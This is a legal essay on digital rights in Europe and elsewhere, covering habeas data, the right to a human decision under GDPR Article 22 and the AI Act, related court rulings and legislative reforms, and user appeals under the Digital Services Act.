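On 29 October 2015, the European Parliament (2015) adopted a second resolution by 342 votes to 274, with 29 abstentions. The resolution called the response of the European Commission, the EU's executive, "highly inadequate". Agence Europe's *Parliament calls for Snowden charges to be lifted* (2015) reported that the main centre-right and conservative groups voted against it this time. A call for member states to drop any charges against Snowden and protect him from extradition passed by only 285 votes to 281. The motion before the European Parliament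 (2015) went through the eight actions in turn.

| Action in 2014 | Position in October 2015 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adopt the EU's data protection package in 2014 | Negotiations were under way | The EU adopted the GDPR and a directive on police data in April 2016 |
| 2. Conclude an "umbrella agreement" with the US on data shared for law enforcement, with proper redress for EU citizens | Negotiators had initialled a draft, and a bill giving Europeans redress was before Congress | Congress passed the bill, and the agreement took effect in February 2017 |
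| 3. Suspend Safe Harbour, the scheme under which companies sent personal data to the US | The Commission had not suspended it, but the EU's Court of Justice struck it down on 6 October | The court struck down its replacement in 2020; a third scheme began in 2023 |
| 4. Suspend the agreement that gives the US data on bank transfers to trace terrorist funds | The Commission had disregarded the request | The agreement stayed in force |
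| 5. Evaluate data-sharing arrangements with other countries and act on any privacy violations | Parliament asked for a report on the gaps by the end of the year | In 2017 the Court of Justice, at Parliament's request, found a draft deal with Canada on air passengers' data incompatible with EU rights |
| 6. Protect the rule of law, press freedom, professional confidentiality and whistleblowers | Progress was limited, and the Commission had not examined an EU scheme for whistleblowers | The EU adopted a whistleblower directive in 2019, which leaves national security to member states |
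| 7. Develop a strategy for greater European independence in IT | Parliament was disappointed by the Commission's inaction | The EU later took up the aim as "digital sovereignty" |
| 8. Make the EU a "reference player" for democratic and neutral internet governance | Parliament welcomed the Commission's support for the aim | The action had no target by which to judge success |

This is a respectable record for a resolution that was not binding, as Access Now's *European Parliament seeks surveillance reform* notes. But Parliament cannot take credit for all of it, because the Commission had proposed the data protection package in January 2012, well before Snowden was publicly known. The whistleblower directive would have done little to help someone in Snowden's position.

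The plan is much less convincing as a version of habeas corpus. Most of its eight actions are instructions to other institutions, and several concern industrial policy or diplomacy. Someone who suspected a government of reading their email could not have relied on any of them in court. Only the umbrella agreement was specifically meant to give individuals a way to seek redress.

In Parliament, 544 members supported asking the Commission to suspend Safe Harbour, but the Commission treated suspension as an option for later. A court challenge by one person ended Safe Harbour. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of his data, and then challenged the authority's refusal to investigate. It took him more than two years to get a ruling, which is slow by the standards of habeas corpus.

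The current scheme for data transfers to the US includes an individual remedy. A European who suspects unlawful American surveillance can complain through a national data protection authority, and the Data Protection Review Court can review the result and order corrections. The complainant is told only that the reviewers either found no violation or ordered a remedy, not whether any surveillance took place. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the scheme in September 2025. Secrecy may be unavoidable in intelligence work, but it removes the part of habeas corpus in which the jailer tells the prisoner and the judge the true cause of the detention.

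### Images, minds and human government

Giappichelli's *Habeas corpus digitale*, a recent Italian book on criminal law, ties the term more literally to the body, defining digital habeas corpus as the right to control one's own bodily image. It covers taking, creating, storing, sending and spreading intimate images, and treats making a deepfake (a realistic fake produced with AI) as a different wrong from circulating one. Some of the hard cases involve consent that changes over time. For example, a person may let a partner keep a photograph but want it deleted after they separate, and it is uncertain how far criminal law can help if the partner doesn't share it.

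Criminal law also mostly applies after the damage is done. The book discusses an alternative that Italy has offered since 2021. Anyone aged fourteen or over can report to the data protection authority if they have good reason to fear that someone will use a platform to spread sexually explicit images of them without their consent. The authority is a regulator, but it must decide within 48 hours, even faster than the writ's three days. Speed matters at least as much here as it does for a prisoner, since strangers can copy an image thousands of times in an afternoon.

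In *New Technologies or New Human Rights*, a paper for a 2018 congress, the constitutional lawyer Piotrowski coined two more variants. *Habeas mentem* would protect people's thoughts from technological intrusion and keep evidence obtained that way out of court. *Habeas potestatem humanam* is a right to be governed by humans. Piotrowski wants constitutions to confirm that software alone may never define a person's rights, freedoms and obligations, though officials and judges could still use it as a tool.

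Piotrowski bases this right on human dignity and on the idea that the people, rather than algorithms, are sovereign. In support, Piotrowski argued in 2018 that no AI system could take part in a dialogue that might persuade it to change its opinion. That argument is now outdated, because language models routinely revise their answers in response to arguments, sometimes too readily.

Despite its Latin name, Piotrowski's principle also differs from habeas corpus in purpose. The principle concerns who makes a decision, while habeas corpus requires whoever holds the power to answer for it. Charles I and Darnel's jailer were both human, and that did not protect Darnel.

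### National charters and the EU declaration

Rodotà's declaration was one of many. UNESCO had counted more than 50 declarations and frameworks on the internet by 2015, and researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center listed 42 rights from 30 such initiatives. Three later European texts differ widely in legal force.

Spain's Charter of Digital Rights, which the government published in July 2021, says that people may request human supervision and intervention, and may challenge automated decisions by AI systems that affect them personally or financially. Few national charters state a right to a human decision as clearly. But the charter has no legal force of its own, so anyone in Spain who wants to enforce the right must rely on another law, usually data protection law.

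Portugal's parliament passed its Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Era as a statute in May 2021. When someone uses an algorithm to make a decision that significantly affects people, the people affected must be told of it, and the decision must be open to appeal and audit "as provided by law". These requirements are binding, though the quoted phrase means that the details depend on other laws. The charter does not expressly require that a human hear the appeal.

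The EU's Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the presidents of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed in December 2022, promises human supervision of all algorithmic outcomes that affect people's safety or fundamental rights. This is broader than most laws on automated decisions because it applies whether or not the software decided alone. Like the Spanish charter, however, it is only declaratory, so citizens cannot sue to enforce it.

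American politicians and campaigners use similar titles for quite different projects. Krishna, a contributor to the Federalist Society, defines "digital bills of rights" as legislation that creates individual rights against third parties, usually technology companies. Digital Watch's *US Internet Bill of Rights unveiled as response to global safety laws* describes a proposal aimed largely at governments. The proposal's supporters say the EU's Digital Services Act is one of the laws that have eroded civil liberties, although European scholars of digital constitutionalism tend to see the act as progress.

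### What a digital writ could do

Of these proposals, habeas data comes closest to habeas corpus. One can imagine a version that covers decisions as well as records. Suppose a welfare agency's software flags a disabled man for fraud and stops his payments. He applies to a judge, who gives the agency three days to certify the true cause. If the agency can cite only a score, or no legally recognised ground for stopping the payments, the judge orders it to resume them.

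A remedy like this would fit any continuing deprivation, such as a frozen bank account or a suspended licence, because the judge can restore what the person lost. It would work badly for a rejected job application, since the employer may have hired someone else by the time of the hearing. It would not help people who never find out that software affected them.

The obvious objection is the number of cases. A jailer holds a limited number of prisoners, but one faulty program can stop ten thousand people's payments overnight, and no court could hear ten thousand cases in a week. One answer is that an agency facing such a duty would have a strong reason to test its software first and make sure it could explain the results. Another is to let a tribunal hear one case on behalf of everyone affected. Both are plausible, but a legislature is unlikely to fund enough judges to hear the cases when these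 measures fail.

Such a writ would be a right to contest a decision, except that the agency would have to justify the decision first. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding errors might prefer that to having a tired official approve each refusal.

### Should constitutions protect digital rights?

If charters are too weak to enforce, an alternative is entrenchment, which means putting a right into the constitution so that an ordinary majority cannot remove it. Juliane Müller argues for this in *Rights in the Digital Age* (2025), a report from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy.

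The main argument for entrenching the right in a constitution is durability, since a constitutional right is harder to amend than a statute and overrides any statute that conflicts with it. In a federation, it can also give everyone the same protection wherever they live. Müller, in *Rights in the Digital Age*, also thinks entrenchment can check private companies, provided that courts apply constitutional rights between private parties. She criticises the Digital Services Act and similar laws for relying on companies' own risk assessments, which are done in private and can reduce people's rights to one consideration among many.

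Müller's report also contains evidence for the opposing view. The UN Human Rights Council resolved in 2012, 2014 and 2016 that people have the same rights online as offline, which suggests that enforcing existing rights matters more than adding new ones. Müller accepts that most digital rights are adaptations of older ones. Courts can often adapt the older rights themselves, as Germany's did in 2008 when it derived protection for laptops from the country's 1949 constitution. She responds that mass data collection and algorithmic government call for clearer wording. Her argument seems strongest in countries where judges are reluctant to interpret old texts broadly.

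Putting digital rights in a constitution also makes mistakes harder to correct. Portugal's 2021 charter included an article against disinformation under which the state would support fact-checking bodies and encourage "quality seals" for trustworthy media. Critics feared a form of official censorship, and the president asked the Constitutional Court to review the article. Parliament repealed most of it in August 2022, fifteen months after the charter's publication. If the article had been in the constitution, removing it would have taken a two-thirds majority.

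Müller recommends constitutional provisions that are both robust and flexible. In practice this means broad principles, and the broader the principle, the more its meaning depends on the judges who apply it. A detailed clause avoids that problem but goes out of date sooner. For example, a provision that followed Piotrowski's 2018 description of AI too closely would already be obsolete.

Some countries have added related protections to their constitutions. Brazil added the protection of personal data to its list of fundamental rights in 2022. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and information derived from it, which is close to Piotrowski's *habeas mentem*. Guido Girardi, a former senator who championed the amendment, then bought a headset that records the brain's electrical signals and sued its American maker, Emotiv, for keeping his data.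 In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data. Girardi could bring the case because Chile already had a fast-track court action for people whose constitutional rights are under threat.

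## Where does the law already give a right to a human decision?

The oldest binding version of the right, which predates all of these charters, is in a French law of January 1978 on data processing, files and liberties. France passed it a few years after *Le Monde* revealed a plan to link government records on citizens through a single identification number. The law barred courts from basing any ruling that assessed someone's behaviour, even partly, on an automated profile of that person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer who wrote about the right for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, treats this law as the right's first appearance.

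The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 extended a version of the French rule to every member state, without the stricter treatment of judges. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with significant effects if the decision was based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for example their creditworthiness or performance at work. The directive allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Member states had to put the right into national law, and their courts could interpret it narrowly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a credit score only prepared a decision if a person at the lender made the final decision.

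Article 22 of the GDPR replaced the directive's rule and has applied directly across the EU since May 2018. It gives people a right to be free of decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Unlike the directive, the GDPR includes an exception for explicit consent and lists human intervention as a safeguard.

### One loan refusal, step by step

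Suppose a nurse in Cologne applies online for a €6,000 loan to buy a used car. The bank's software gets her credit score from an agency, compares it with a cut-off and refuses her within a minute.

The refusal is plainly a decision. If the software had only placed her application lower in a clerk's queue, the bank could argue that nobody had decided anything yet.

The word "solely" has limited the right since 1978. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities warned organisations against inventing human involvement to avoid Article 22. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data. The nurse's refusal still counts as solely automated if a clerk at the bank signs forty refusals an hour without opening a file. But if the clerk reads her file and sometimes approves people below the cut-off, Article 22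 no longer applies to the bank's decision, even if the clerk relied mostly on the score. The bank can therefore avoid the article by employing a real reviewer. This is arguably a success, since the nurse then gets a human decision without having to ask for one.

The effect must also be serious. The refusal may not change the nurse's legal position, because she had no legal right to a loan. But the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision the article covers.

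The bank has broken the law unless one of three exceptions applies. The first is that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract. The authorities read "necessary" strictly, so the bank would have to explain why a less intrusive method, such as having a clerk decide, would not have worked. This would be easier for a bank that receives a hundred thousand applications a month than for one that receives fifty. The second is that EU or national law authorises the decision and also protects the applicant's interests. The third is explicit consent, which must be freely given. It is doubtful that the nurse's consent is free if the bank will not consider her application without it.

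If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, that statute sets the safeguards. Tighter conditions apply when the software uses sensitive data, such as information about her health.

Article 22 thus combines two of the forms a right to a human decision can take. It prohibits decisions made by machines alone, and where an exception allows them, it usually gives the person a right to contest the result. If the bank ignores the article, the nurse can complain to a data protection authority or sue for compensation. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to a fine of €825 million against Uber.

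### When a credit score is itself a decision

The nurse has a further problem if the bank does employ a real clerk. The clerk knows her score but not how the credit agency calculated it, and the agency, which does know, can say that it never refused anyone a loan.

A lender refused a loan to a German applicant, whom the EU's Court of Justice called OQ, after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to delete some that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld which facts it used and how it weighted them, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also maintained that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ sued, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the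 Court of Justice whether producing a score could be a decision under Article 22.

In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if the third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The judges gave "decision" a broad meaning because, under a narrow one, neither the credit agency nor the lender would have had to explain the score. They also settled an old argument by describing Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not object.

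The agency therefore needs its own exception. It has no contract with the nurse, though it might try to rely on the bank's, since the exception covers a contract with "a data controller" without specifying which one. German law had a provision on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

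Lawyers will dispute what "draws strongly" means. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores surely meets the test, but one that checks their payslips and refuses 60 might not. The reasoning could also extend beyond lending, to fraud or tenant scores that the scoring company's customers follow almost automatically.

The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having a person sign it. But it does so by moving the obligation to an earlier stage, at the credit agency, where a human who reviews the nurse's score cannot give her the loan.

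### What the person must be told

A right to contest a score is of little use to people who don't know what produced it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. For years, lawyers disputed whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The GDPR's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached, but a preamble is not binding on its own.

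In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice ruled on how an automated credit assessment must be explained. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found CK's credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet, which had supplied the assessment, said little about how it had reached it. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to obtain the result. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

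The agency might tell the nurse that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment or two more years at her current address. She could then check whether she really missed the payment. This kind of explanation is less helpful to someone who suspects that the whole rule is unfair, because it takes the rule for granted. A company can also choose which of many possible changes to mention, and may prefer the ones that sound reasonable.

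The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for newer systems. If an agency used a language model to write a plausible explanation of a score afterwards, the explanation would satisfy the Court only if it matched what the scoring system had done with the nurse's data.

Companies may still invoke trade secrets, but a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied people access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court ruled that such a blanket exclusion was incompatible with the GDPR.

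### The AI Act's different approach

If the bank's clerk makes a real decision, and the bank does not rely on the score heavily enough for *SCHUFA* to apply, these rules do not cover the nurse. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some cases that Article 22 misses, because it regulates "high-risk" systems whether or not a human takes part in the decision. The high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness and many systems used in hiring, education, public benefits and policing.

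Article 14 of the act requires the companies that build such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. The article mentions automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

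None of this gives the nurse a claim, because Article 14 imposes a duty on manufacturers and a regulator enforces it. Her individual right comes from Article 86, which lets a person demand that the organisation that used the system clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 therefore covers the clerk who relied partly on a score, but it gives the nurse only a right to an explanation, not a right to have the decision reconsidered.

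She will also have to wait, because the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes two "omnibus" bills, one on AI and one on data, that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved the AI bill on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. Article 14 is among the postponed duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which was due to apply from August 2026, but it depends on the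 classification of systems as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in the postponed chapter. A bank that received a request for an explanation today would therefore have a reasonable argument for refusing it.

### Britain reverses the starting point

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but since February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22. An organisation may now take significant decisions by software alone on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old approach, which forbids such decisions unless an exception applies, now applies only to those that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

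A British bank that refuses the nurse no longer has to show that automation was necessary. She can ask for a review afterwards, much as she could with a German bank relying on the contract exception. The change may make little practical difference to people who ask for a review, but it matters more to those who never complain, because they lose a rule that might have meant a clerk handled their file from the start.

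The British text is clearer than the GDPR on what counts as a solely automated decision, which it defines as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When organisations judge whether a person was meaningfully involved, they must consider how far profiling contributed to the result. But Article 22D lets a government minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a minister could decide either way on whether rubber-stamping an automated result is enough.

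### Versions outside Europe

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives people two rights when an automated decision has a major impact on their interests. They can demand an explanation, and they can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The article also prohibits companies from using automated decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices.

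Two treaties also contain the right. The Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, Convention 108+, protects a person from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". On its face, this requires that the person be heard but does not specify by whom. When diplomats agreed the text in 2018, only a human could have considered a written objection in any useful sense. A language model can now read the nurse's letter and recalculate her score, and the wording does not clearly rule that out. The convention needs 38 ratifications to take effect, and Shany counted 31 in December 2023, three of them from outside Europe.

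The African Union's convention on cyber security and data protection dates from 2014 and took effect in June 2023, and 15 states had joined by the end of that year. Its rule on automated decisions closely follows the EU's 1995 directive and likewise covers only processing that evaluates "personal aspects" of someone. It omits the directive's exceptions for contracts and authorising laws, which makes the African text one of the strictest as written.

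The United States has no general federal right of this kind, but several states do. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that let consumers opt out when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. Businesses must comply by January 2027. For a human to count as involved, the person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The rules would help the nurse less than the mention of lending suggests, because the state's privacy act exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

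In Colorado, a privacy law in force since July 2023 lets consumers opt out of profiling that feeds into significant decisions. A company can refuse the request if a human was genuinely involved in the decision. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader AI law that would let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start date and reconsidered its terms before it could take effect.

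| Law | Who is covered | Form of the right | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone whose data an organisation processes under the GDPR | Prohibition with three exceptions, usually with a right to contest where one applies | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by most systems on the high-risk list | Explanation only | A decision based on the system's output, even if a human took it, with significant effects that the person considers harmful |
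| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Anyone whose data an organisation processes under UK law | Right to contest; prohibition with exceptions for sensitive data | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
| China: Article 24 | Anyone whose personal information an organisation handles under the law | Explanation and a right to refuse | A solely automated decision with a major impact on the person's rights and interests |
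| Convention 108+ | People in states that have ratified, once it is in force | Right to have one's views considered | A solely automated decision that significantly affects the person |
| African Union convention | People in states that have ratified | Prohibition | A solely automated evaluation of personal aspects with legal or substantial effects |
| California's rules | Residents dealing with businesses under the state's privacy act | Opt-out, or an appeal to a human instead | Technology that replaces human decisions in listed areas such as housing and work |
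| Colorado's privacy law | Residents acting as consumers | Opt-out | Profiling that feeds into significant decisions, unless a human was genuinely involved |

Most of these rights no longer apply once a human takes a real part in the decision. This gives organisations an incentive to add a person, so it is important to check what that person does. Only Article 86 of the AI Act clearly covers decisions made jointly by humans and AI systems, but it is the weakest of these rights because it offers no review.

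### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The Commission's other omnibus bill, on data, would amend the GDPR. The Commission presented it in November 2025 as a simplification that would leave the level of protection unchanged. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's proposed wording for Article 22. The new wording would replace people's "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if it meets one of the three existing conditions. The contract condition would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

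EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticized both changes. Its *Beyond Simplification* argues that the bill turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The first complaint is weaker than it sounds, because a rule that allows something only under three conditions forbids it otherwise. The new sentence would therefore permit almost exactly what the old one does. Losing the word "right" could still matter in court, because judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and may read conditions for a permission more broadly. The change to the contract exception is more serious. The nurse can currently argue that software was not necessary because a clerk could have decided her application.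 That argument would fail under the Commission's wording. She would keep the right to contest the refusal, since the Commission did not propose to change the paragraph that provides it.

National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, initially rejected the idea. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) explains that the compromise text of 20 February 2026 deleted the whole amendment, and so would have left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, welcomed the deletion as one sign that the most dangerous proposals were losing support, but still called for the whole bill to be rejected.

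The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a third compromise text dated 21 May, brought back an amendment to Article 22. This version restored the "right not to be subject" and set out the safeguards of human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a chance to contest the decision. But according to the accompanying recital, a company relying on the contract exception may automate a decision even if a human could take it. The company should choose the less intrusive option when several automated solutions work equally well, but this comparison does not include a decision by a human.

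According to a Council of the European Union note to ambassadors dated 1 June 2026, many government delegations had complained repeatedly about the lack of an impact assessment, especially for changes to the GDPR that could affect fundamental rights. The complaint is fair, because nobody had estimated how many decisions would move from people to software if the contract exception became easier to use, which is the main thing a legislator would want to know.

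Two committees in Parliament published a joint draft report in late June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed earlier that month. Members have since submitted more than 1,000 amendments to the bill.

The Council of the European Union announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that governments had agreed their negotiating position. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, ambassadors had failed to adopt a text two weeks earlier, mostly because of disputes over other matters, such as trade secrets. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final text. Talks with Parliament can begin only when it has its own position, which Rudl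 (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. Member states' leaders had asked for agreement on all the pending omnibus bills by the end of 2026, so this one will miss the deadline. Until both institutions approve a final text and it takes effect, the 2016 version of Article 22 remains the law, as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

### Is a new human right emerging?

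Shany thinks these laws are developing into a human right under international law. Most of them grant digital rights, which a legislature can create for consumers or data subjects and later take away. A human right belongs to everyone, cannot be lost or given up, and places duties on states, including a duty to protect people from companies. Shany finds it hard to derive a right to a human decision from privacy, free expression or due process, so recognising it would mean creating a new human right.

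In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) assesses whether this right is becoming a human right by looking at how advocates justified new human rights in the past. They made moral claims, analysed the problem that the right would solve, and showed broad political support. Lawmakers who want a right to a human decision have made many moral claims. They argue that automated decisions can be arbitrary or discriminatory, that nobody is accountable for them, and that software judges a person's "data shadow" instead of the person. They describe the problem as a technology that is spreading quickly with uncertain effects. As evidence of political support, Shany notes that the right now appears in documents written with constitutional ambitions, such as the Spanish and Italian declarations and the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and in Convention 108+,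 which its drafters intended as a human rights instrument. Shany therefore considers the right "well on its way" to recognition.

By Shany's own account, the right to a human decision still lacks political support. Lawmakers rarely claim that nations broadly agree on it, although Shany expected this to change as more countries adopted it. Since 2023, California has added an opt-out, but Britain has abandoned its general prohibition on machines deciding alone, and the Commission has tried to weaken the EU's. Both Britain and the Commission kept the right to human intervention after the decision, so support for that right looks firmer than support for the prohibition.

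The number of laws also overstates how many countries reached the idea independently. The African convention and Britain's rules both derive from the 1995 directive, which borrowed from France. This suggests that the African convention's fifteen member states and a British statute are partly evidence of European influence. That does not defeat Shany's argument, since human rights have often spread by imitation.

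A harder problem is that a human right should be inalienable, and Article 22 lets people consent to automated decisions. The nurse can waive the prohibition by ticking a box, but her consent brings in safeguards that include a right to contest the result, so she cannot waive that right in the same way. If any part of the existing law has the character of a human right, it is probably the right to contest.

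Shany calls the method mostly descriptive. It can show that a right to a human decision resembles earlier claims that succeeded, but not that it deserves to succeed. Shany also concedes that the right's contents are still unsettled, since the texts differ on which decisions it covers, how much a human must do, and whether it is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. Shany suggests that a resolution of the UN Human Rights Council or General Assembly could speed up recognition and settle these questions. To draft it, China, the EU and the African Union's members would have to agree on one of their own versions.

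## What can people demand when a platform suspends or removes them?

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of breast cancer, with eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed a nipple. Instagram's rules allowed nudity for that purpose, but its software failed to detect the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese and removed the post before anyone at the company had looked at it. Instagram restored the post only after Meta's Oversight Board, which hears a tiny share of disputes over content, selected the case for review.

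A statute now entitles users in the EU to reasons and an appeal when a platform suspends or removes them. A ride-hailing driver who is locked out of the app loses his income the same day, and European law has begun to give drivers stronger protection than it gives other users.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

If Instagram removed the same picture today from a user in Lyon and then suspended her account, she could rely on the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). The Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024.

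Article 14 requires a platform's terms to explain in plain language what the platform restricts and how it enforces those restrictions, including what it leaves to algorithms and what to human reviewers. When enforcing its terms, the platform must act diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression. This article matters because platforms rarely remove anything for being illegal. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

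Article 14 requires platforms to have rules, which the Bonn chat room lacked, and gives a judge grounds to question how a platform applies them. It gives less guidance on what the result should be, because "due regard" does not settle which of the competing interests should prevail. Meta could argue, for example, that a strict nudity rule protects other users, and that the EU's Charter protects Meta's freedom to run a business.

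Under Article 17, Instagram must give the Lyon user clear and specific reasons by the time the restriction starts. It has to identify the facts and the contract term it relied on, explain how she can appeal, and disclose whether software found the post or made the decision. The same duty applies if a platform hides a post from other users or stops paying its author. The duty does not cover bulk commercial spam or removals that an authority has ordered.

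Users have no right under the EU's Digital Services Act to respond before a suspension begins. Germany's Federal Court of Justice required more in July 2021, when it ruled that Facebook's terms had to promise users notice of a planned suspension, the reason for it and a chance to respond. It is unclear how far national judges can still require this now that the EU has uniform rules.

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must decide complaints "not solely on the basis of automated means" and with the "supervision" of suitably qualified employees. The act's right to a human decision is therefore a right to contest. Software may remove a post and suspend an account, and a person has to be involved only if the user complains. How much that person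 must do is debatable. "Not solely" suggests that someone contributes to each decision, but "supervision" could describe one employee watching over thousands of answers that software drafted. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are generally exempt. Other platforms must decide complaints "without undue delay", but have no fixed deadline.

A human reviewer also needs information that the software did not have, because someone who sees only the same material may well repeat its mistake. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. The Commission's actions against Meta were still open in February 2026, according to MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026).

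If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. She chooses the body and pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if she wins. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a complex case. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. She can go to court at any stage, even without trying these steps first.

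### How often users win

Platforms use software to remove more posts than any workforce could. TikTok reported removing about 189 million videos worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, 164 million of them by automation. That is roughly 1.8 million automated removals a day.

The European Commission counted 165 million appeals to platforms in the act's first two years, of which 30 percent succeeded. The rate was higher in the most recent reports. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* totals the largest platforms' disclosures for the second half of 2025, when they decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million, or 39 percent. TikTok reversed 46 percent, Snapchat 12 percent and YouTube 10 percent. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 94 percent, presumably because most of its disputes concern product listings. Google Search received another 17.8 million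 complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

The Commission presents the reversals as a success for users, which is fair, since those people got back a post or an account that they might otherwise have lost. The figures are much less useful as a measure of error. If a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 users complain and 20 of them win, the reversal rate is 40 percent, but we still don't know how many of the other 950 posts were wrongly removed. A low rate could mean that YouTube makes better decisions in the first place, or that its reviewers are more reluctant to change them.

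Complaining also carries a risk. Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the same half-year, nearly all at YouTube. It is impossible to tell from the total whether these people were abusing the system or were persistent users with a poor grasp of the rules.

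Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. The bodies reached 7,770 decisions, and 85.5 percent went against the platform. The Commission's figure for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the previous half-year was 52 percent of closed cases. The 85.5 percent figure probably overstates how often a reviewer looked at a post and disagreed with the platform, because a body may rule for the user by default when the platform sends it nothing to review.

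### Suspended accounts

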